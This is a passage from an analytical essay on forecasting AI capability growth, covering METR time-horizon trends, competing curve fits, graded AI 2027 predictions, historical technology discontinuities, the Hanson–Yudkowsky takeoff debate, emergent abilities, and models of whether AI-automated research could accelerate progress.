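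A forecast based on a shorter record would have been more accurate here. METR's original report noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calls that estimate speculative because it rested on six data points. But extrapolating from it would have given a horizon of 5 to 16 hours for February 2026, and the measured horizon was 12 hours. Forecasts from longer records were more accurate on average in Farmer and Lafond's tests, but they are less accurate when the rate has just changed, and in early 2025 six points were too few to show whether it had.

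A fourfold miss is quite ordinary if Farmer and Lafond's line relating speed of improvement to noise holds for METR's trend. A doubling time of seven months is a rate of 1.19 a year, and at that rate the line gives a K of about 0.92. A forecast one year ahead from six past yearly changes then has a 95% range of roughly 15 minutes to 40 hours. This estimate is crude, because the line was fitted to costs and the fastest technology behind it, DNA sequencing, improved at only 0.84 a year. METR's series had also looked much smoother before 2025 than a K of 0.92 would suggest, which made the seven-month trend look more dependable than it was.

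Forecasts from the newer trend also vary widely. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over the next two years, that interval implies an increase of between 23-fold and more than 110-fold. It reflects the uncertainty in measuring past models and doesn't account for a change in the rate.

### Curves that start out alike

So far the forecaster has assumed exponential growth and had to worry only about its rate. But growth can also level off or speed up, and early data hardly distinguish these cases. A common curve for growth that levels off is the logistic S-curve:

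h = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the quantity, L is the ceiling it approaches, r is its initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, when it reaches half the ceiling. The curve is almost exactly exponential long before t₀. It falls below that exponential by a fraction h/L, so it is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. If each measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, the shortfall may not be noticeable until the quantity is halfway to the ceiling, with only one doubling left. Combining several measurements reveals it sooner, but only if their errors are not all in the same direction.

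The table shows three invented quantities that start at 1. The exponential one doubles every seven months. The S-curve starts out almost the same but has a ceiling of 50. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 21 | 8 | 7.0 | 11 |
| 42 | 64 | 28 | 420 |
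| 63 | 512 | 46 | 3.8 million |

After 21 months, the largest value is only 1.5 times the smallest, a difference that could easily be too small to distinguish from METR's measurement error. After 63 months, one quantity has nearly stopped growing, while the one in the last column is close to becoming infinite because all its doublings would be over by month 70.

A close fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. METR reported that an exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But a horizon that doubles every seven months grows more than a thousandfold in six years, so the unexplained 2% still allows typical errors of about a third. All three curves in the table would also show a close fit over their first 21 months.

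*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several shapes to AI models' abilities over time, including a straight line, a curve that accelerates and one that reaches a ceiling. Their forecasts differed greatly, but the data barely favoured any of them, so the choice depended on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Epoch AI had similar difficulty distinguishing a single step up in the rate of progress from a continuing acceleration. The scenario *AI 2027*, discussed below, relied partly on the idea that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which is sympathetic to that idea, concedes that METR's measure did not yet support it very well.

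### A plateau that did not come

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued for the S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future. If their estimate was right, growth was already slowing in early 2026.

The S-curve fits the data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to their logarithms. They then compared the errors in minutes, so the newest models count for far more than the older ones. A 20% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, is 35 minutes, several times the whole horizon of GPT-4. The S-curve also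 has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge these problems and present the plateau only as a plausible alternative.

Later models went well past the ceiling implied by the logistic curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here was 6 June 2025. The leading models released just before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old tasks, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had reached 289 minutes by the time the preprint appeared in February 2026, although its confidence interval was wide and it was not one of the 15 models. Opus 4.6, released the same month, had a horizon of 12 hours on the newer tasks.

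Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the basic language model and one for the gains from training it to reason. They proved that a product of S-curves can look exponential as long as new curves keep starting, and that it flattens after the last one. Computing's succession of devices worked in much the same way. They estimated that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off.

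That forecast was also too low, since the seven-month trend reaches only about five hours by July 2026 and Opus 4.6 had exceeded that in February. It is harder to judge from time horizons whether growth flattened after July, because METR can no longer measure them reliably. But the ECI kept rising into November, with no sign of a plateau. Ge and colleagues are still right that the answer to their question depends on whether there will be another advance as large as reasoning, which cannot be predicted from a curve fitted to past horizons. The version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

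### Forecasts of AI in 2025

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent, far better than people at every mental task, by the end of that year. The group included many figures that others could check, and it graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It also compared them with a survey run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results of that survey. SWE-bench Verified, in the table, is a version of the SWE-bench programming test.

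| Quantity | Forecast by | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Both sets of forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the benchmark would rise 13 percentage points from 72%, but it rose 2.5. The survey's respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Forecasters can therefore overestimate technical progress while underestimating commercial success, and a single accuracy score would not show that these errors are in opposite directions.

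The AI Futures Project calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. It got this figure by averaging the grades for each category of prediction. Averaging the grades for individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the 65% figure because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computation, which it considers less informative than AI's abilities. That is reasonable, but the group was grading its own work and chose the method after seeing the results.

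The grade for the time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Horizons at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got the lowest grade. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025, so the error was more in the starting point than in the rate of change.

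A central trajectory in the group's model puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. This prediction will be difficult to grade because METR has no task longer than 30 hours.

Other forecasts soon turned out too low. A researcher who now works at METR published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The next month, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative. In other fields, experts have not reliably forecast better than a trend line. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

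Progress that is slower than forecast also shifts dates more than progress that is faster by the same factor. For an event expected in 20 years, progress at half the expected pace means a delay of 20 years, while progress at twice the pace, roughly METR's error in the year to February 2026, brings it forward by only ten. When *AI 2027* appeared, it predicted full automation of programming in about 20 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, this takes 31 months, until late 2027, and the rise to superintelligence ends in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The group also expected computation and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

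## How often technologies jump off their trends

Most of the forecast errors so far came from ordinary variation or from a change in the rate of progress, but a sudden jump in level can make a forecast wrong by decades in a single year. Hanson expects no jump in AI larger than those computing has already had, so his view depends on how often large jumps happen and what causes them. The most thorough search found ten events in history that each brought more than a century of progress at once. AI has had several lasting changes in its rate of improvement, but only AlphaGo looks like a jump of ten years or more, and that estimate is rough.

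### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2021, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. (One earlier summary counted 37.) For each new record, the researchers calculated

jump in years = (new record − old record) / past yearly gain − years elapsed.

One of AI Impacts' cases is the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In 1909 the fastest ocean liner averaged about 26 knots, and liner records had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year, the rate that AI Impacts' result implies. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the ocean in a modified bomber, at 106 knots. At the old rate, that gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. It took ten, so the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

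The result depends on which curve the researchers extend. A steady gain of 0.22 knots a year since 1841, when the liner records begin, implies a starting speed of about 11 knots. If speeds had instead grown exponentially from 11 knots to 26, the flight would have been only about 100 years ahead. The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

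Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look small in fast-moving fields. The first nuclear weapons released over 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosives, or about 11 doublings. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve fourfold, so this jump was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress. On a trend that doubled every year, it would have been equivalent to only 11. Training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, so a ten-year jump would require an increase of about 10-million-fold. AI could therefore have jumps that matter a great deal but are small when measured in years.

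### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Ten of them caused jumps that were worth at least a hundred years of progress and clearly departed from a well-established trend.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
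| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
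| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too short or noisy for the jump to mean much, though some of those jumps nominally exceeded a century.

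In several of the ten cases, a new kind of device had been improving before it appeared in the record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly about as fast as the liner that held the Atlantic speed record in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes kept getting faster for 16 years before one had the range to cross the Atlantic, so all that progress entered the record at once. Similarly, a missile's engines burn for only a short part of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that they would beat aeroplanes by a huge margin as soon as they had the range.

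Nuclear weapons and the superconductor came from new science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin. The Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* owed more to unusual ambitions than to better technology. Germany built the gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds.

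Jumps often come with a change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year and then by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace checked this pattern only quickly, but it suggests that forecasters who see a jump should consider raising their estimate of the future rate.

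### How common large jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, gathering about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). The 32% is therefore at best an upper limit on the base rate for similar technologies.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to estimate a base rate from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It counts 12 of them, or 24%, as having had a big discontinuity, mostly based on their Wikipedia articles. A commenter from the AI Impacts project replied that the group had already investigated eight of the 50, nearly all of which the post counted as big, and had found jumps in only three. If the other big cases held up at the same rate, the base rate would be about 10%.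 The post estimates that 8% of technologies have jumps that would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and that the chance of such a jump in those technologies is about 1% a year.

Both estimates also depend on what the researchers measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found that nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power by weight, but it found no clear progress in cost. In 2014 dollars, producing one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is crude because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

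AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smoother in whatever people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. The other trends AI Impacts studied fit this idea. It found 32 large jumps across 16 features of products, such as the size of ships, but none in six measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. The categories are loose and the second group is small. Still, a broad measure of what AI can do should jump less often than a score on one narrow test.

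### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

Hanson's case against large jumps in AI relies on evidence about innovation in general. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he draws on research into how often scientists cite one another's papers. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. Many papers have few citations, and the most-cited ones account for a fairly small share of the total. Hanson argues that a field with unusually large advances should have an unusually unequal distribution. He told AI Impacts that even mathematics, where a few powerful results seem to matter most, has the same distribution as other fields.

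He also points to records showing that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time, and to research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements. Even large ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. AI Impacts' data partly support him, because even in a sample chosen for its jumps, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

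The evidence from citations is weaker. Citations may reflect how a paper ranks within its field instead of how much it improves anything. Suppose the best paper in one field makes a technology 10% better, and the best paper in another makes one a thousand times better. If researchers in both fields cite their best paper equally often, their citation curves look the same. Hanson added this possibility to his post, though he thought it unlikely. Companies also now do much of the leading AI research and publish only part of it, so citations miss some of the most important advances.

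Even if most advances are small, a rare one can be very large. Suppose a field makes 10,000 advances with an average size of 1. On a lognormal curve, which roughly fits citations, the largest might be about 33 (if the natural logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 1.1). On a power law with an exponent of 1.2, it would be about 360. Most advances are below average on both curves, and a small sample might not distinguish the two. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls very lumpy advances "quite rare", which is easier to defend than the claim that AI will not have one.

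### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has disputed this view since he and Hanson debated it on their shared blog in 2008. His main example in later exchanges was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, without using any of the knowledge people had built up about the game. Within days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the world's best players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an AI system can improve very fast without repeating the work of a whole civilisation.

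Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change estimates of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how common big earthquakes are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. His argument is reasonable if forecasters already know the distribution of advance sizes well, but the record of AI research is short, so a single extreme case should change their estimates more than another earthquake would change estimates of earthquake frequency.

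*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which concerns the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, instead frames the disagreement as whether early human-level systems will improve mainly through continued progress on existing designs or through new designs that improve much faster. Superconductors are a precedent for the second possibility. The first of the new ceramics was 26 years ahead of the old trend, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before.

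Yudkowsky has also compared AI to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if every hundred splits cause 99 more but grows exponentially if they cause 101, so a slightly larger pile can release vastly more energy. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this is separate from the jump in the power of explosives. The comparison applies to AI only if AI systems improve themselves fast enough to set off a similar reaction.

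In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued against a sudden arrival of powerful AI. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. Slightly worse AI would already transform the economy and military power, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that had changed a great deal. As a test, he proposed that world output should double over some four-year period (a rate of 0.17 a year) before it first doubles within a single year (a rate of 0.69).

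Yudkowsky answered that a weaker version can exist without having much effect. Companies may not invest heavily until they see a striking result, and the weaker version may not provide one. The ten large jumps give both men some support. Shorter-range aeroplanes, smaller rockets and telegraph lines on land all came before the devices that set the Atlantic records, as Christiano would expect, but none could cross the ocean, so they do not appear in those records. Someone who followed the devices themselves would have had years of warning. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano, because no weaker bomb came first and physicists generally did not think such weapons were possible until a few years before they existed.

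### Four advances in AI

AlphaGo is the best candidate for a jump in level. DeepMind reported in 2016 that a version running on a single machine had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, which implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. Chess programs gained 50 points a year, and at that rate the lead equals more than 21 years of progress. But Go programs had been improving unusually fast since about 2006, when researchers adopted a new search method. If they were gaining 100 points a year, the lead equals about 11 years of progress.

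Some of that lead probably came from higher spending on compute. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts once listed Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check, but AI Impacts' investigation includes chess and no Go series. On DeepMind's own ratings, AlphaGo then rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 5,185 two years later, so progress also sped up. AlphaGo Zero, the version that impressed Yudkowsky, was only 327 points above the best version from early 2017. It stood out for how little human knowledge it needed.

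Deep learning's 2012 breakthrough looks more like a trend break. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best entry's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% in 2012 with AlexNet. Measured in percentage points, AlexNet made about four years of progress in one, putting it about three years ahead of the trend, though that trend is based on only two contests. AI Impacts didn't count this as a discontinuity, but the error rate kept falling, reaching 3.6% in 2015. The natural log of the error rate fell by 0.09 in the year before AlexNet, 0.45 in AlexNet's year, and about 0.51 a year over the next three. The year 2012 was therefore the start of a faster trend, much like the one in the trend-break column of the opening section's table.

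Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was partly a jump, worth about four years of efficiency gains, and partly a gradual improvement. At the time, its gain in translation scores was ordinary for a good year. When Google researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by about two points on a 100-point scale.

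Reasoning models brought a small jump in capability and a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, and the faster rate has since contributed much more than the jump. A jump of three points on the ECI would be enough to explain why the fitted break came before the first reasoning model, and it equals only about four months of progress at the earlier rate. On some tests, the early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the training compute, or about 17 months of growth in compute.

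These cases count less against Hanson's claim that AI will have no unusually large jump than against the idea that AI improves at a constant rate. A search for jumps can also miss a change in the rate of improvement, which matters most to a forecaster. AlexNet put the error rate only three years ahead of its earlier trend, but a forecast that kept the old rate of improvement would have been far off by 2015.

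### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and models above a certain size did much better. Such abilities would be hard to forecast, since results from small models would give no warning of them.

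Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability often result from how answers are scored. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and a model's error rate on each digit halves with every tenfold increase in training compute. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, its score is p¹⁰.

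| Training compute | Error per digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 78% |

In arithmetic, a model's error per digit falls at a constant rate, while its share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3 models improved smoothly instead of suddenly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in ability came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similar way.

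Their explanation does not cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A smoother score can also hide a change that matters in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for its user.

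A sudden jump between model sizes can also be gradual in time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each step in the table takes about 17 months, and the rise from 0.6% to 35% takes nearly three years. If a company released only one model per step, users would see two abrupt improvements, but the company could see the change coming by measuring the error on each digit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that briefly training a smaller model on a task can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in larger models. In some cases, this let them predict the ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

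## Whether AI research done by AI will change the rate

People did nearly all the research behind the trends in computing, and their numbers grew slowly. Chip makers took 43 years to increase their research effort eighteenfold. If AI systems could do the research, a developer could add researchers by running more copies of a program, and each advance in AI would make those researchers better or cheaper. Past rates would then be a poor guide, because they depended on a limited supply of human researchers. The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. By late 2026 AI was noticeably speeding up AI research, but nobody had shown that the process could sustain itself.

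People loosely call this process recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. They focus on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computation stay fixed.

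### The feedback model

The growth equation that described chips also describes the argument about AI:

g(A) = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is now algorithmic efficiency, and research effort R no longer comes only from people. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that methods which make training cheaper also make finished models cheaper to run.) Putting A in place of R gives

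g(A) = c × A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 1, β is 2/3, 1 or 4/3, and the first doubling takes eight months, a rate close to a threefold improvement a year.

| Doubling | λ/β = 1.5 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
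| Fourth | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Seventh | 2 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| Tenth | 1 month | 8 months | 64 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 6.7 years | 23 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. With a ratio of 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in the first 39 months, so it must stop applying before then. With a ratio of 0.75, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. In this model, an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, whereas Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow from such machines.

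The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly it accelerates. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the tenth doubling would take more than four months instead of one.

The table also leaves out the effect of AI taking over AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ at 1, a thousandfold increase in research effort would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast, which is hard to believe. With λ at 0.3, because the extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, progress would be about eight times as fast. So even if growth later slowed, it could do so from a much higher rate.

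### Estimates of the ratio

Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β for three subfields of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They relied heavily on *Estimating Idea Production*, whose test on computer chess suggested that the usual method overstates the returns to research.

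That method divides one growth rate by another, so its answer depends on the accuracy of both. The ratio of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use becomes 2.1 if research effort still triples every year but algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, as Ho guessed. They also cite Gundlach's finding that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which gives ratios of 0.83 and 0.37. Plausible ratios therefore fall on both sides of 1, and the existing data are not enough to distinguish an explosion from a slowdown.

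The low estimates deserve more weight than they usually get, because the feedback model holds hardware fixed. If many past gains appeared only as developers trained larger models, then AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have looked for methods that pay off at large scale because they expected more computation each year, and that they might have found other methods if computation had been fixed. Nobody has tested this, because computation has never stopped growing.

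All the estimates also describe human research. Copies of one AI model might duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower λ, or share results instantly, which would raise it.

### Scarce computation for experiments

AIs that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and models that it never released.

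Suppose research effort, R, depends equally on the number of researchers and the computation available for experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If computation is fixed, a hundred times as many researchers raise R only tenfold. The condition for acceleration changes from λ > β to λ/2 > β. The fastest column of the table, where λ = 1 and β = 2/3, no longer meets this condition, and each doubling there would take 12% longer than the last.

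Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computation used in experiments. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability, because training that model takes less computation every year. It doesn't help if they have to test ideas at, for example, a tenth of the scale of the largest training run. Each test then uses a tenth of that run's computation, however efficient the methods are, so the number of tests a year stays the same. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow with the largest runs. It is not known whether they do. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much larger at scale than in small tests.

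Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing computation, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

Hardware would not stay fixed for long in practice. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this second feedback loop could relieve the hardware shortage. But factories and data centres take years to build, while a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately.

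### The slowest step

Research can hit the same kind of bottleneck as software releases, which rose far less than coding activity. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, research becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 0.9, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

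Training is another slow step, since a large run can take three months or more. In the table's fastest column, the sixth doubling takes less time than that. Developers could shorten training runs once methods are more efficient, or keep improving an existing model through post-training. It is uncertain how much either would help.

AI may also improve only some parts of the technology. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. One is likely in the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, because a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed. There is no obvious limit to the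 gains from better training data or model designs.

Hanson's forecast is about human-level ability across all work, and faster AI research may not produce that as quickly as it produces AI that is better at programming. AI systems can test a change to a training program within hours. But *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of them, and that for most problems the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. This is a stronger objection to sudden progress in medicine or management than in AI research. The objection would weaken if faster research produced systems that learn from much less experience.

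### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on how much research AI now does comes from the companies that build it, and each uses its own measure. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. AI "leads" at the second-highest level, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was done without human involvement.

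According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. A change in what staff write down could therefore move the figure, though hardly from 1% to 26%. Anthropic also notes in its September 2026 post on the index that its own models did the rating. More importantly, the share of research led by AI does not measure how much faster research goes. If the AI-led 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

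OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. By OpenAI's figures, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. This weakens the conclusion Ramez Naam drew in September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

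Tests of particular research skills have had mixed results. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. On optimisation problems, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

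Outsiders can watch the price of renting chips for signs that AI progress is accelerating. If better algorithms make each chip more useful faster than factories can supply new ones, rental prices should rise. Todd thinks they might be rising, though a surge in customer demand would also raise them. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

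### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate how much AI would have to help. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is estimated at 1. Judging by past models, increasing effective compute 2.7-fold, or one unit on the natural logarithm, adds about 6.5 ECI points. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

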